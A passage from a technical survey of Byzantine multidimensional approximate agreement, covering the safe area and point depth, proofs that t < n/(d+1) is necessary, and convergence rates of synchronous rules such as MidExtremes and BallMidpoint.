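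Dutta and Pisula (2026), in *Near-Optimal Centerpoints in Polynomial Time in the Ambient Dimension*, use depth to prove validity directly. If every closed half-space containing p contains more than t points, then every such half-space contains at least one honest point. So no hyperplane can separate p from the honest points, and p lies in their convex hull.

The depth description makes several properties of the safe area easy to see:

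- If t + 1 parties send the same point, that point is in the safe area, since every half-space containing it contains all t + 1 copies. This is reasonable because at least one of the senders is honest. In the earlier example with ten parties and t = 2, one honest party and two liars reported (10, 0), so the point had depth 3 and was safe. With only one liar supporting it, its depth would have been 2 and it would not have been safe.
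- If t is at least 1, a corner of the hull of all n points that only one party sent is never in the safe area, because some half-space contains that corner and no other point.
- Adding a point to those a party holds never removes anything from the safe area, because it cannot reduce the number of points in any half-space. Raising t while the points stay the same can only shrink the safe area.

Depth also connects the safe area to the classical notion of a centerpoint. A centerpoint of n points is a point of depth at least n/(d+1), and every finite set of points has one by the centerpoint theorem. On a line, n/(d+1) is n/2 and a centerpoint is a median.

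The centerpoint theorem is equivalent to the result, already proved, that the safe area is non-empty whenever n > (d+1)t. To derive the theorem from this result, let t be the largest whole number below n/(d+1). Then n > (d+1)t, so the safe area contains a point. Its depth is at least t + 1, which is at least n/(d+1), so it is a centerpoint. Conversely, if n > (d+1)t, then n/(d+1) is greater than t, so every centerpoint has depth at least t + 1 and lies in the safe area.

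The safe area and the set of centerpoints coincide when t is the largest whole number below n/(d+1), but they can differ when t is smaller. For six points in the plane and t = 1, both require a depth of 2. For seven points and t = 1, the safe area still requires a depth of 2, but a centerpoint needs at least 7/3, which means 3, so in a regular heptagon the safe area is larger than the set of centerpoints. Abbas and colleagues state that safe points and centerpoints are equivalent whenever n > (d+1)t, but their proof covers only the largest possible t.

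Abbas and colleagues also require a safe point to lie strictly inside the hull of the honest points, while convex validity allows it to lie on the boundary. In the example with honest points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a liar at (2, 2), the only candidate, (1/2, 1/2), lies on a side of the honest triangle, so no point is safe in their sense. Their theorem guarantees a strictly interior point if t < ⌊n/(d+1)⌋ and the points are in general position, which in the plane means that no three lie on a line. For one liar in the plane, this requires six parties instead of four.

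### Trimming in every direction

On a line, a closed half-space is a half-line, so p has depth at least t + 1 exactly when at least t + 1 values are less than or equal to p and at least t + 1 are greater than or equal to p. The safe area therefore runs from the (t+1)-th smallest value to the (t+1)-th largest, the interval left after deleting the t lowest and t highest values. For sensor C in the first round of the earlier example, it runs from 2.4 to 2.8.

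For d = 1, the condition n > (d+1)t becomes n > 2t, the familiar limit for synchronous networks with signatures.

In higher dimensions, every direction gives an interval of this kind. Projecting the points onto a line in that direction turns each into a number, and the interval is the range of the numbers left after deleting the t lowest and t highest. A point is in the safe area exactly when its projection lies in the interval for every direction. The coordinate method checks only the d axis directions.

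If n > 2t, each of these intervals is nonempty, but there may be no point whose projections lie in all of them. This happens with t = 1 and three points at the corners of a triangle. In each direction, trimming leaves only the middle of the three projections, and no point of the plane projects to the middle value in every direction.

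## Why t < n/(d+1) is necessary

In a synchronous network with n ≤ (d+1)t, no protocol can guarantee termination, convex validity and ε-agreement together, even if it uses signatures, runs for more rounds or exploits the tolerance ε. An empty safe area rules out only the safe-area method, so the general result needs a separate proof. That proof needs only corrupted parties that give a false input and otherwise follow the protocol.

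### Three parties in the plane

Suppose three parties, one of which may be Byzantine, start at the corners of a triangle, with A at (0, 0), B at (1, 0) and C at (0, 1). Let ε = 0.1, and suppose some deterministic protocol satisfies all three conditions. If all three are honest, A exchanges messages with the others and eventually outputs a point.

Now let B be Byzantine but behave exactly as an honest party with input (1, 0) would. A receives the same messages as before and therefore outputs the same point. Only A and C are honest, so convex validity requires A's output to lie on the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 1). If instead C is Byzantine and behaves as an honest party with input (0, 1) would, A's output must lie on the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 0). A cannot tell these situations apart, so its output must lie on both segments, which meet only at A's own input, (0, 0).

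By the same reasoning, B must output (1, 0) and C must output (0, 1). When all three are honest, their outputs are at least 1 apart, ten times the tolerance. A larger ε does not help, because the same argument works for a larger triangle.

This can happen with ordinary ballots. Suppose three voters each divide a total weight of 1 among the options a, b and c, and each puts all of it on a different option. The three ballots are the corners of the triangle of legal ballots, so each voter has to output its own ballot and they don't reach agreement.

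Every party is honest in the run where agreement fails, but they end up far apart because each must allow for one Byzantine party. The bound therefore concerns t, the number of Byzantine parties the protocol must tolerate, not the number actually present, although in one passage Melnyk states it using the number present.

### The general construction

Suppose 2 ≤ n ≤ (d+1)t. The parties can then form between two and d + 1 groups of 1 to t members each. All members of a group start at the same point, and the groups' points are the corners of a simplex (a segment, triangle, tetrahedron or higher-dimensional counterpart). Mendes puts one group at the origin and each of the others at distance 2ε along its own axis. For example, with d = 3 and t = 2, eight parties form four pairs at (0, 0, 0), (2ε, 0, 0), (0, 2ε, 0) and (0, 0, 2ε).

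Suppose a deterministic protocol satisfies all three conditions, and consider a party in group i.

1. *Termination.* If every party is honest, this party outputs some point y after a finite time.
2. *Indistinguishability.* Pick any other group j. Its members could all be Byzantine, since there are at most t of them, and could follow the protocol with corner j as their input. Every message would be the same, so the party in group i would still output y.
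3. *Convex validity.* With group j Byzantine, the honest inputs are all the corners except corner j. So y lies in the hull of those corners, which is the face of the simplex opposite corner j.
4. *Geometry.* Every point of a simplex is a weighted average of the corners in exactly one way, and the points of the face opposite corner j are those that give corner j weight 0. Since this holds for every group j other than i, all the weight is on corner i, and y is corner i itself.
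5. *ε-agreement.* The same is true of every group. If every party is honest, the outputs are the corners, which are at least 2ε apart, so the protocol violates ε-agreement.

Indistinguishability holds because a deterministic party's output depends only on its own input and the messages it receives. It is not one of the three conditions in the problem's definition.

The dimension matters only in step 4, which needs each point to have a single set of weights. This can hold for d + 1 points but never for d + 2, because by Radon's theorem some point is then a weighted average of each of two disjoint groups. For example, suppose four parties with t = 1 start at the corners of the unit square. The party at (0, 0) must output a point in each of the three triangles that include its corner, and these triangles share the segment from (0, 0) to the centre of the square. The other three parties' segments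 also end at the centre, so all four parties can output that point.

The proof works as long as two of the corners are more than ε apart. Knowing in advance that all inputs lie in a bounded region therefore does not reduce the number of parties needed, unless the region is at most ε across or has fewer than d dimensions, like the triangle of legal ballots.

A randomised protocol can beat the bound only if it has a substantial chance of failure. Suppose a protocol violates some condition with probability at most p, whatever the Byzantine parties do. For each group j, the probability that some other party's output misses the face opposite corner j is then at most p. If this happens for no group, every party outputs its own corner and agreement fails. With d + 1 groups, agreement therefore fails with probability at least 1 − (d+1)p when everyone is honest. That probability cannot exceed p, so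 p is at least 1/(d+2), or 1/4 in the plane.

### Exact agreement and the step from one liar to many

Vaidya and Garg proved the bound in 2013 for exact agreement in synchronous networks. They start with t = 1 and n = d + 1. The inputs are the origin and the d unit vectors, each with one coordinate equal to 1 and the rest 0, so they also form a simplex. A common output must lie in the safe area, which here is the set of points in the hull of every d inputs. The hull that leaves out the i-th unit vector contains only points whose i-th coordinate is 0, so the origin is the only point common to these d hulls. The hull that leaves out the origin contains only points whose coordinates sum to 1, so no point lies in all d + 1 hulls.

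In approximate agreement, the outputs may differ, so each party's output has to lie only in the d hulls that include its own input. The one point in all of these hulls is that input. The contradiction then comes from the distance between the outputs, not from the lack of a common point.

The approximate version of the bound is the stronger result. Identical outputs are also within ε of each other, so a protocol for exact agreement with n ≤ (d+1)t would also solve the approximate problem. An impossibility proof for exact agreement, however, may not extend to approximate agreement. In an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1, no point lies on all three sides, but the centre is within 0.29 of each, so the lack of a common point does not by itself rule out agreement with ε = 0.5. The proof that each party must output its own corner rules out agreement for every ε below 1.

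The two problems do differ on graphs, where the inputs are vertices and approximate agreement allows honest outputs to be neighbouring vertices. *Towards Round-Optimal Approximate Agreement on Trees* (2025) restates the known result that exact agreement on a graph requires t < n/ω, where ω is the size of the largest set of vertices that are all neighbours of one another. It also shows that approximate agreement has no similar lower bound. For example, if all the vertices are neighbours, each party can output its own input.

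To extend their result from one liar to t liars, Vaidya and Garg use a simulation technique from Lamport, Shostak and Pease's 1982 paper on the Byzantine generals problem. Suppose a protocol worked for six parties in the plane with t = 2. Three parties could then run it among themselves, each playing two of the six roles and giving both roles its own input. Each party would handle messages between its own two roles internally and send the rest over the network.

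If one of the three parties is Byzantine, it controls only two roles, which the protocol tolerates. The honest roles have the same inputs as the honest parties, so the convex hulls of their inputs are identical. Each honest party outputs whatever its first role outputs, and these points are valid and close together. The three parties would then have solved the problem with one of them Byzantine, which is impossible. In d dimensions, d + 1 parties each play up to t roles, and each group in the general construction corresponds to one of these parties.

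### Why outputs cannot leave the safe area

The same change of roles shows that any protocol with convex validity must converge to a point in the safe area of the inputs, as *Centroid Approximation with Multidimensional Approximate Agreement Protocols* proves. Suppose it converged to a point outside. Then the hull of some n − t inputs would not contain that point. Those n − t inputs could be the honest ones, with the other t parties Byzantine but following the protocol with the same inputs as before. Every message would be the same, so the protocol would converge to the same point, which would violate convex validity.

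For the four parties at the corners of the unit square, the safe area is just the centre, (0.5, 0.5). Suppose the protocol has them all output (0.4, 0.4). The coordinates of this point sum to 0.8, but every point in the hull of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) has coordinates that sum to at least 1. If the party at (0, 0) was faulty, the other three parties' outputs are invalid.

Strictly, this argument applies only to a point that all the honest parties output. A party outside the chosen n − t becomes Byzantine when the roles change, and its output then no longer matters. In approximate agreement, an honest party can therefore output a point slightly outside the safe area. Suppose the parties at the corners of the square share their inputs by Byzantine broadcast, and each outputs the point at distance ε/2 from the centre in the direction of its own corner. All four outputs are outside the safe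 area, but those of opposite parties are exactly ε apart, so ε-agreement holds. Each output also lies on the segment from the party's own corner to the centre, so it is valid whenever that party is honest.

In general, a party's output must lie in the hull of every group of n − t inputs that includes its own. It must also lie within ε of the hull of every other group, because the honest members of that group might have to output points inside that hull. A party's ability to output a point outside the safe area therefore disappears as ε shrinks to zero.

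For exact agreement, this gives a second proof of the bound. If at most t parties are at each corner of a simplex, then the face opposite each corner contains at least n − t inputs. The safe area therefore lies inside every face, and since the faces have no point in common, it is empty. Mendes uses this to show that the safe area can be empty whenever n ≤ (d+1)t.

The argument also works for conditions other than convex validity. Cambus and colleagues require outputs to lie in the smallest ball containing all the honest inputs. They prove, by changing which parties are honest and which are Byzantine, that the agreed point must lie in the smallest enclosing ball of every group of n − t inputs.

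### What the liars do not need

The Byzantine parties in these proofs never equivocate, stay silent or send a malformed message. *Centroid Approximation with Multidimensional Approximate Agreement Protocols* points out that nothing distinguishes such a party from an honest one. This is why the tools that help against other attacks are useless here:

- Digital signatures prove who sent a value, but a liar can properly sign a false input.
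- Byzantine broadcast ensures that everyone receives the same value from a sender, and in the proof everyone already does.
- Extra rounds only let the parties exchange more messages that are identical in all the situations they need to tell apart.

The bound holds even if the parties send their inputs to a server that never fails, which then sends each party a point to output. The server receives the same corners whichever group is lying, so it would have to send each party's own input back to that party. Cambus and colleagues give the same limit, t < n/(d+1), for convex validity in federated learning with a server of this kind.

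Ghinea and Liu-Zhang likewise observe that the bound t < n/2 on the line requires no complex attack, because the possibility that some parties are Byzantine is enough to restrict what honest parties may output. Their impossibility results also hold when the adversary must choose which parties to corrupt before the protocol starts. In the simplex construction, the liars do not need to know the other inputs or coordinate during the run.

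### The separate requirement t < n/3

Without signatures, the parties also need t < n/3 in every dimension. To show this, Vaidya and Garg consider inputs whose coordinates are all equal, such as (2.0, 2.0, 2.0). The convex hull of such inputs contains only points with equal coordinates, so every valid output has equal coordinates too. Parties that hold single numbers could therefore solve the one-dimensional problem with the same n and t by repeating their number in every coordinate, running the d-dimensional protocol and outputting one coordinate of the result. But without signatures, the one-dimensional problem is impossible to solve when t ≥ n/3.

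Dufay and colleagues explain that, for exact agreement, t < n/3 comes from the agreement condition, while the dimension-dependent limit comes from convex validity. With three parties on a line, one of them Byzantine, taking the median fails only because the Byzantine party can send the two honest parties different numbers, which signatures would expose. When the three parties are instead at the corners of a triangle in the plane, agreement fails even if the Byzantine party sends both honest parties the same point.

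Together, the two requirements give n > max(3, d+1)·t without signatures and n > (d+1)t with them. The table shows the smallest number of parties that satisfies each condition for t = 10.

| Dimension d | With signatures | Without signatures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 31 |
| 2 | 31 | 31 |
| 3 | 41 | 41 |
| 10 | 111 | 111 |
| 100 | 1,011 | 1,011 |

Signatures reduce the number of parties needed only on the line. In the plane, the two requirements coincide, and in higher dimensions convex validity is the stricter one. Signatures may still be useful in other ways, such as simplifying broadcast.

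Vaidya and Garg also proved that n > max(3, d+1)·t is enough for exact agreement without signatures, and hence for approximate agreement. *Network-Agnostic Multidimensional Approximate Agreement with Optimal Resilience* (Ghinea, Melnyk and Milentijević, 2026) accordingly describes the resilience limits for purely synchronous networks as tight. In asynchronous networks, the limit falls to t < n/(d+2), because another t parties may be honest but slow.

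Weakening validity removes the dependence on d. Milentijević and Schmid take the smallest ball enclosing the honest inputs and require only that outputs lie within a fixed multiple of its radius from its centre. Their synchronous protocol works whenever n > 3t, in any dimension.

### Inputs that cause no trouble

The bound concerns the worst case. If n ≤ (d+1)t, some inputs make agreement impossible, but others still have a non-empty safe area.

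Take six parties in the plane with t = 2, one party too few. If five of them are at the corners of a regular pentagon and the sixth is at its centre, the sixth party's position lies in the hull of every four of the points, and this remains true if the points move slightly. If the six parties are instead at the corners of a regular hexagon, the centre is again safe, since leaving out two corners always leaves at least one of the three long diagonals intact. But if one corner moves slightly off its long diagonal, the three diagonals no longer meet in one point, and the safe area becomes empty.

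Even when t ≥ n/(d+1), the parties can use Byzantine broadcast to obtain the same n points and check whether the safe area is empty. If it is not, they all output the same point in it. Otherwise, they all report failure. This protocol never produces an invalid point, but it does not guarantee that the parties output a point.

A Byzantine party can often force a failure. Suppose two honest parties in the plane are at (0, 0) and (1, 0), and the third party is Byzantine. If the Byzantine party claims (0.5, 0), the safe area is that single point, and the honest parties can agree on it. If it claims (0.5, 0.001), the three points form a thin triangle and the safe area is empty. By the earlier proof, the honest parties then have to keep their own inputs, which are 1 apart.

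This example also shows how strict convex validity is. The point (0.5, 0) is within 0.001 of all three sides of the thin triangle, so the parties could agree on it if validity allowed an error of 0.001.

### If the faulty parties' inputs count

The proofs need faulty parties whose inputs validity ignores. Whether those parties are malicious matters less.

Suppose faulty parties can only crash, so they start with true inputs and follow the protocol until they stop. If validity still counts only the inputs of parties that never fail, the bound stays the same. The members of group j could send all their messages and crash just before they output anything. The other parties would receive the same messages as if nobody had crashed, but corner j would no longer count as an honest input.

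Definitions for crash faults usually count the inputs of crashed parties too. Mendes, for example, describes the standard consensus problem as requiring the output to be the input of some party, whether or not that party later fails. Any weighted average of inputs that the parties receive is then valid, and the bound no longer applies. In each of t + 1 synchronous rounds, every party passes on all the inputs it has heard. At most t parties crash, so no party crashes in at least one round, and after that round all the remaining parties know the same inputs. They can then output the average, in any dimension and for any t < n.

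Another way around the bound is to assume that every party can test whether a point is an acceptable input. Dotan, Stern and Zohar (2022) do this in *Validated Byzantine Asynchronous Multidimensional Approximate Agreement*, and require outputs to lie in the convex hull of the points that pass the test, rather than in the hull of the honest inputs. Under this definition, t < n/3 is enough in any dimension, even in asynchronous networks, and they prove that this limit is optimal.

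The bound disappears because a liar's ballot now counts as much as an honest one, provided it passes the test. The test alone would not remove the bound, because the three ballots that each put all their weight on a different option are legal and would pass. If validity still referred to honest ballots, the problem would remain unsolvable for three voters with one possible liar.

This weakens the guarantee considerably. Suppose all honest voters cast the same ballot, (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), which favours c. Convex validity would require them to output exactly that ballot. Under the definition of Dotan and colleagues, any legal ballot is a valid output, even one that favours a.

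The definition fits better when the parties do not produce the inputs themselves. Dotan and colleagues give the example of servers that receive signed values from clients and treat only properly signed values as valid. A Byzantine server can choose which client's value to submit, but it cannot invent one. The signature does not, however, show that the client told the truth.

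## Synchronous algorithms and how fast they converge

If n > max(3, d+1)·t, the honest parties in a synchronous network can find a valid point without signatures. They can either agree on one exactly, in a number of rounds that grows with t, or move closer together step by step until they are within ε of each other.

### Exact agreement

In Vaidya and Garg's exact algorithm, each party sends every coordinate of its input by Byzantine broadcast. All honest parties then hold the same n points, one per party. Each honest party computes the safe area of these points and outputs a point from it by a rule fixed in advance, so their outputs are identical. The rule could be to take the point with the smallest first coordinate, breaking ties by the second coordinate, then the third, and so on.

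Parties can safely broadcast each coordinate separately, because each party still combines whole points. A faulty party can only make everyone record the same false point for it.

The parties need a fixed rule for choosing a point because the safe area may contain many. If five parties start at the corners of a regular pentagon and t = 1, the safe area is the small pentagon in the middle. If each party chose the safe point nearest its own input, they would output five different points.

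The n broadcasts run in parallel, so the algorithm takes as many rounds as one broadcast, which is at least t + 1 for a deterministic protocol.

### One iteration of the approximate method

In each iteration of the approximate algorithms, every party sends its current point by consistent broadcast, computes the safe area of the points it accepted, and moves to a point in that area.

Without signatures, Melnyk's consistent broadcast takes two message rounds. Each party sends its point to everyone, then sends everyone a list of the points it received. A party accepts a sender's point if at least n − t lists contain it. Two honest parties cannot accept different points from the same sender. If they did, each point would appear in at least n − t lists, so at least n − 2t parties would have sent lists supporting both. That is more than t, so at least one of them would be honest, but an honest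 party never lists two different points for one sender.

Skipping the lists would halve the number of message rounds but require more parties. Vaidya and Garg prove that iterative algorithms in which parties send only their current points need n ≥ (d+2)t + 1, even in a synchronous network. Without the lists, a liar can send different points to different parties so that their safe areas have no point in common.

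### Why all the safe areas share a point

Even with consistent broadcast, some honest parties may accept a liar's point while others do not. As before, a party that holds n − t + k points computes its safe area by leaving out only k points at a time, because at most k of its points come from liars.

Leaving out t points every time can make the safe area empty. Suppose n = 4 and t = 1, the honest points are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and one honest party accepts nothing from the faulty party. If it left out one of its three points at a time, it would get the three sides of the triangle, which have no point in common. Since k = 0, it should use the whole triangle as its safe area.

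Keeping the group size at n − t also ensures that the safe areas of all honest parties share a point. Melnyk proves this using a global view, which consists of every point that at least one honest party accepted. Consistent broadcast allows at most one such point per sender, so the global view has at most n points. It includes all the honest parties' points, and its safe area is nonempty because n > (d+1)t.

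Every group of n − t points in one party's local view is also a group of n − t points in the global view. The party therefore intersects some or all of the hulls that define the global safe area. Leaving out hulls never shrinks an intersection, so every local safe area contains the entire global safe area.

In the example with four parties, suppose the liar claims (2, 2) and only the party at (0, 0) accepts that value. That party's safe area is the single point (1/2, 1/2). The safe area of the other two honest parties is the whole triangle, so all three safe areas contain that point.

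### Choosing a point

Any point in the safe area preserves convex validity, but some rules for choosing the point never bring the parties together. Melnyk, citing earlier work, writes that every deterministic choice of a safe point solves the problem, which is too strong. Suppose there are four parties on a line with t = 1, and each takes the largest safe point when it holds three points and the smallest when it holds four. The honest values are 0, 1 and 1, and the liar sends 0, which only the party at 0 accepts. That party holds 0, 0, 1 and 1, so its safe area runs from 0 to 1 and it stays at 0. The others hold 0, 1 and 1, have the same safe area, and stay at 1. The liar can repeat this forever.

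Choosing the middle of the safe area avoids this problem. On a line, all the safe intervals share some point c. If the honest values run from L to U, every midpoint lies between (L + c)/2 and (c + U)/2, so the spread at least halves. In higher dimensions, the middle of a region has several reasonable definitions.

The simplest choice is the centre of the smallest axis-parallel box around the safe area. The one-dimensional argument applies to each coordinate, so every coordinate's range halves. In the plane, the centre of the box always lies in the safe area. If it did not, some line through the centre would have the safe area strictly on one side. But every line through the centre of a rectangle leaves one complete edge on the other side, or on the line itself, and the safe area touches all four edges.

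This can fail in three dimensions. If the safe area is the triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), its box is the unit cube, whose centre (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) lies outside the triangle.

### MidExtremes

Függer and Nowak (2018), in *Fast Multidimensional Asymptotic and Approximate Consensus*, proposed MidExtremes, a rule that works in any dimension. Each party finds the two points of its safe area that are farthest apart and moves to the midpoint between them. Függer and Nowak proved that each iteration multiplies the diameter of the honest points (the largest distance between any two of them) by a factor of at most √(7/8) ≈ 0.935. Earlier rules that tolerate Byzantine parties had factors that approached 1 as the dimension or the number of parties grew.

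The proof only requires that every two safe areas intersect. Let one party choose a and b, two points farthest apart in its safe area, with midpoint m, and let another choose a′ and b′ in the same way, with midpoint m′. Let c be a point in both safe areas. Then a and b are each within |a − b| of c, and a′ and b′ are each within |a′ − b′| of c. By the triangle inequality, any two of the four chosen points are at most |a − b| + |a′ − b′| apart. Let γ be the largest distance between any two of them.

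For any point x, the distance to the midpoint m satisfies

|m − x|² = ½|a − x|² + ½|b − x|² − ¼|a − b|².

Taking x = a′ and then x = b′ shows that |m − a′|² and |m − b′|² are both at most γ² − ¼|a − b|². Applying the same formula to the midpoint m′ gives

|m − m′|² ≤ γ² − ¼(|a − b|² + |a′ − b′|²).

The two lengths on the right add up to at least γ, so their squares add up to at least γ²/2. Therefore |m − m′|² ≤ (7/8)γ². All four points lie in the hull of the honest points, so γ is at most the honest diameter.

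A drawback of MidExtremes is that the farthest pair may not be unique. In an equilateral triangle, for instance, all three pairs of vertices are equally far apart. The parties then need a common coordinate system, party numbers or randomness to break the tie (Aab, Melnyk and Schmid, 2026, *New Contraction Bounds for Multidimensional Asymptotic Consensus in Dynamic Networks*).

### BallMidpoint

Melnyk's BallMidpoint rule, from September 2026, moves each party to the centre of the minimum enclosing ball of its safe area. This ball is unique, so there are no ties to break. In each iteration, the radius of the minimum enclosing ball of the honest points falls to at most 1/√2 ≈ 0.707 of its previous value. This guarantee is better because the proof uses a point common to all the safe areas, not just overlaps between pairs.

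The centre of the ball always lies in the safe area, so the rule is valid. If it lay outside, moving it to the nearest point of the safe area would bring it closer to every point of that area, so a smaller ball would contain the area.

For the contraction factor, place the origin at the centre of the minimum enclosing ball of the honest points, and let P be its radius. Let q be a point common to all the safe areas. For one honest party, let m and ρ be the centre and radius of the minimum enclosing ball of its safe area.

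1. Since q lies in the party's safe area, |m − q|² ≤ ρ².
2. Some point s of the safe area lies on the surface of the party's ball, and the angle at m between the directions to s and to the origin is at least 90 degrees. Otherwise, one could shift the ball slightly towards the origin and shrink it. By Pythagoras, |s|² is then at least |m|² + ρ². (If m is the origin, this holds for any s on the surface.) But s lies in the hull of the honest points, so |s| ≤ P, and therefore |m|² + ρ² ≤ P².
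3. Adding the two inequalities cancels ρ² and gives |m|² + |m − q|² ≤ P².
4. Expanding the squares shows that |m|² + |m − q|² = 2|m − q/2|² + |q|²/2. So |m − q/2|² ≤ P²/2 − |q|²/4, which is at most P²/2.

Every honest party's new point therefore lies within P/√2 of q/2. Since P and q are the same for all honest parties, one ball of radius P/√2 contains all their new points.

The bound is weakest when q is at the centre of the honest ball. If q lies on the surface, so that |q| = P, the same inequality gives a factor of 1/2.

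Melnyk also compares the two rules in a single iteration. In the example, two safe areas are nearly equilateral triangles with sides of about 1/2, and they touch at the centre of a ball of diameter 1 that encloses the honest points. Each triangle's longest side is opposite the shared corner. MidExtremes outputs the midpoints of these sides, which are √3/2 ≈ 0.866 apart. BallMidpoint outputs the centres of the triangles, which are about 0.577 apart.

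### An attack that reaches the bound

Melnyk shows that the factor 1/√2 is tight for BallMidpoint with an example of 13 parties in the plane and t = 4. Four honest parties are at the corners of a square, each at distance 1 from the origin, and five are at the origin. The four liars claim to be very far away, one to the right, one to the left, one above and one below. Each honest party at a corner accepts a different liar's point, while the five at the origin accept none.

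The honest party that accepts the liar on the right holds ten points, so k = 1 and it leaves out one point at a time. Its safe area is nearly the triangle formed by the square's right-hand side and the origin. The minimum enclosing ball of this triangle is centred at the midpoint of that side, at distance 1/√2 from the origin. The other three corner parties move close to the midpoints of the other sides in the same way. The five parties at the origin hold only honest points and their safe area is the whole square, so they stay where they are.

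The four outer parties now form a smaller square, turned by 45 degrees. The liars turn their claims by the same angle and repeat the attack. As the claimed distance grows, the factor approaches 1/√2 in every iteration.

The attack works against BallMidpoint but not against every rule. With BallMidpoint, it leaves the outer parties at distance 0.71 from the origin after one iteration and 0.5 after two. If the parties used the centre of the axis-parallel box instead, these distances would be about 0.35 and 0.25.

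### How fast could a rule be?

Melnyk gives 1/2 as the best known lower bound on the factor and describes the gap between 1/2 and 1/√2 as open in two or more dimensions. In the plane, however, the box rule halves each coordinate's range, and Függer and Nowak state that 1/2 is the optimal rate in dimensions one and two. The gap in the plane therefore remains only for coordinate-free rules, whose results do not depend on the choice of axes.

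The figure of 1/2 comes from one-dimensional results about dynamic networks, whose links may change from round to round. According to Aab and colleagues, it holds for three or more parties. For two parties, of whom at least one hears from the other in each round, *Tight Bounds for Asymptotic and Approximate Consensus* (2017) proves that the limit is 1/3. A party that receives the other's value moves two-thirds of the way towards it. The distance between the parties shrinks to a third of the original whether both values arrive and the parties cross over, or only one arrives and one party stays put.

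When d ≥ 3, a convergence factor of 1/2 per round is only a benchmark for synchronous networks with fixed liars, because the one-dimensional problem doesn't rule out a smaller factor. Convex validity in these dimensions requires at least 4t + 1 parties, and with that many, the selection method of Dolev and colleagues shrinks the spread on a line to at most 1/3 of its previous size each round.

Remembering past misbehaviour also speeds up convergence. Ghinea and Liu-Zhang describe a protocol by Ben-Or, Dolev and Hoch for the line, in which the honest parties detect any liar that causes their views to differ and ignore it from then on. If j liars do this in an iteration, the spread shrinks to at most j/(n − 2t) of its previous size. For example, if n = 31, t = 10 and two new liars attack in each of five iterations, the spread shrinks to at most (2/11)⁵, or about 1/5,000, of its original size.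 MidExtremes and BallMidpoint do not keep track of past liars. Ghinea and Liu-Zhang list the optimal number of rounds in several dimensions as an open problem.

Dynamic networks are harder for BallMidpoint because the regions that different parties compute may overlap only in pairs. Aab and colleagues prove a factor of √(2d/(3d+1)) in such networks without liars, provided that any two parties hear from a common party in every round. The factor is about 0.756 in the plane and approaches 0.816 in high dimensions. They also prove a lower bound of 2/3 for deterministic, coordinate-free rules in which each party uses only the current round's points and doesn't know who sent them. This bound holds when d ≥ 8 and there are at least 241 parties. In the proof, every party receives the corners of a regular simplex. By symmetry, such a rule has to choose the simplex's centre, and the new points allow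 the same construction again. These limits don't apply to the synchronous setting with liars, where all the safe areas share a point.

### Comparing the speeds

The following table shows how many iterations it takes to shrink the spread 1,000-fold at each proven convergence factor. The centroid rule, from Charron-Bost and colleagues, moves a party to the centre of mass of its region. The coordinate-by-coordinate rule, from 2013, halves the range of one coordinate in each iteration.

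| Rule | Measure of spread | Factor per iteration | Iterations, d = 3 | Iterations, d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coordinate at a time | coordinate range | 1/2 every d iterations | 30 | 1,000 |
| Centroid | diameter | d/(d+1) | 25 | 695 |
| MidExtremes | diameter | √(7/8) ≈ 0.935 | 104 | 104 |
| BallMidpoint | radius of minimum enclosing ball | 1/√2 ≈ 0.707 | 20 | 20 |
| Benchmark of 1/2 | any | 1/2 | 10 | 10 |

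MidExtremes is slower than both older rules in three dimensions, but its factor does not get worse as the dimension grows. Függer and Nowak calculate that it is faster than the centroid rule from d = 15 onward. BallMidpoint is the fastest of the four rules in both columns. Milentijević and Schmid reach the same factor of 1/√2 with a related rule that does not guarantee convex validity.

The rows use different measures, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the differences are small. The diameter of a set is at least √2 times and at most twice the radius of its minimum enclosing ball. If BallMidpoint shrinks the radius 1,000-fold, the diameter shrinks at least 707-fold, and one more iteration is enough to reach 1,000. Converting between diameter and coordinate range can lose a factor of up to √d, which is 10 in 100 dimensions.

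These counts are in iterations. With the two-round consistent broadcast, 20 iterations of BallMidpoint take 40 message rounds. An exact algorithm with t + 1 rounds is faster for t up to 38, and it makes the outputs identical. BallMidpoint is faster when t is large or when the parties only need to reduce the spread a little.

### When to stop

The parties can fix the number of iterations beforehand if they know how far apart the inputs can be. Vaidya (2013), in *Iterative Byzantine Vector Consensus in Incomplete Graphs*, notes that this assumption is often realistic. The coordinates of probability vectors lie between 0 and 1, for example, and robots may have to stay within a known region. If the inputs divide a total weight of 1 among three options, they all fit in a ball of radius 0.82. BallMidpoint then runs 20 iterations to bring the honest points into a ball of radius 0.001, even if the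 inputs were already close together.

Without a known bound, the parties can estimate the spread from the inputs they receive, but liars can prolong the run, as they can on the line. Melnyk proposes a preliminary exchange to prevent this. The parties tell one another which inputs they received, and each party computes the centre of the safe area for every report it accepts. These centres lie in the hull of the honest inputs, so their spread cannot exceed the honest spread. Each party uses this spread to estimate the number of iterations and starts from a safe point among the centres.

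The procedure as Melnyk writes it has a gap. With four parties in the plane, a faulty party can send one input to A and a different one to B and C, then repeat the first input in its report to A. Both inputs enter A's set because each appears in two reports. The set then has five points, and the safe area A computes from groups of three can be empty.

Ghinea and Liu-Zhang describe a different method for the line, in which the parties check during the run whether the values are close. It takes one more message round per iteration. The parties use a graded broadcast, which gives each received value a grade of 0, 1 or 2. If any honest party receives a value with grade 2, all honest parties receive the same value with grade at least 1. Once a party has n − t values with grade 2, all within ε of each other, it sends its new value one last time, outputs it and stops.

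This method also works in several dimensions. All honest parties hold the n − t points that the stopping party saw, and these points form one of the groups that define each safe area. Every safe area therefore lies in the hull of points that are within ε of each other, so the new honest points are also within ε of each other. The other honest parties see this in the next iteration and stop. Liars cannot keep the parties running longer than the contraction factor allows, because the honest points alone are enough to trigger the stopping rule.

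### Incomplete networks

So far, every party could send messages directly to every other party. If each party hears only from some of the others, whether agreement is possible depends on the pattern of links as well as the number of parties. Vaidya studies synchronous algorithms in which a party remembers only its current point. He gives a necessary condition and a sufficient condition on the links, but the two differ for d > 1. The necessary condition implies n ≥ (d+2)t + 1, and the sufficient one implies that each party hears from at least (d+1)t + 1 others. Yan and colleagues (2020) use a different rule. In each round, a party sorts the points it received by one coordinate, finds a safe point among the (d+1)t + 1 lowest and another among the (d+1)t + 1 highest, and averages these two points with its own. They prove that the method converges if each party has at most t liars among its neighbours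 and, for any two separate, non-empty sets of parties, at least one set contains a party with (d+1)t + 1 or more neighbours outside that set. The number of links this requires grows in proportion to the dimension.

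## Asynchronous networks and the n/(d+2) bound

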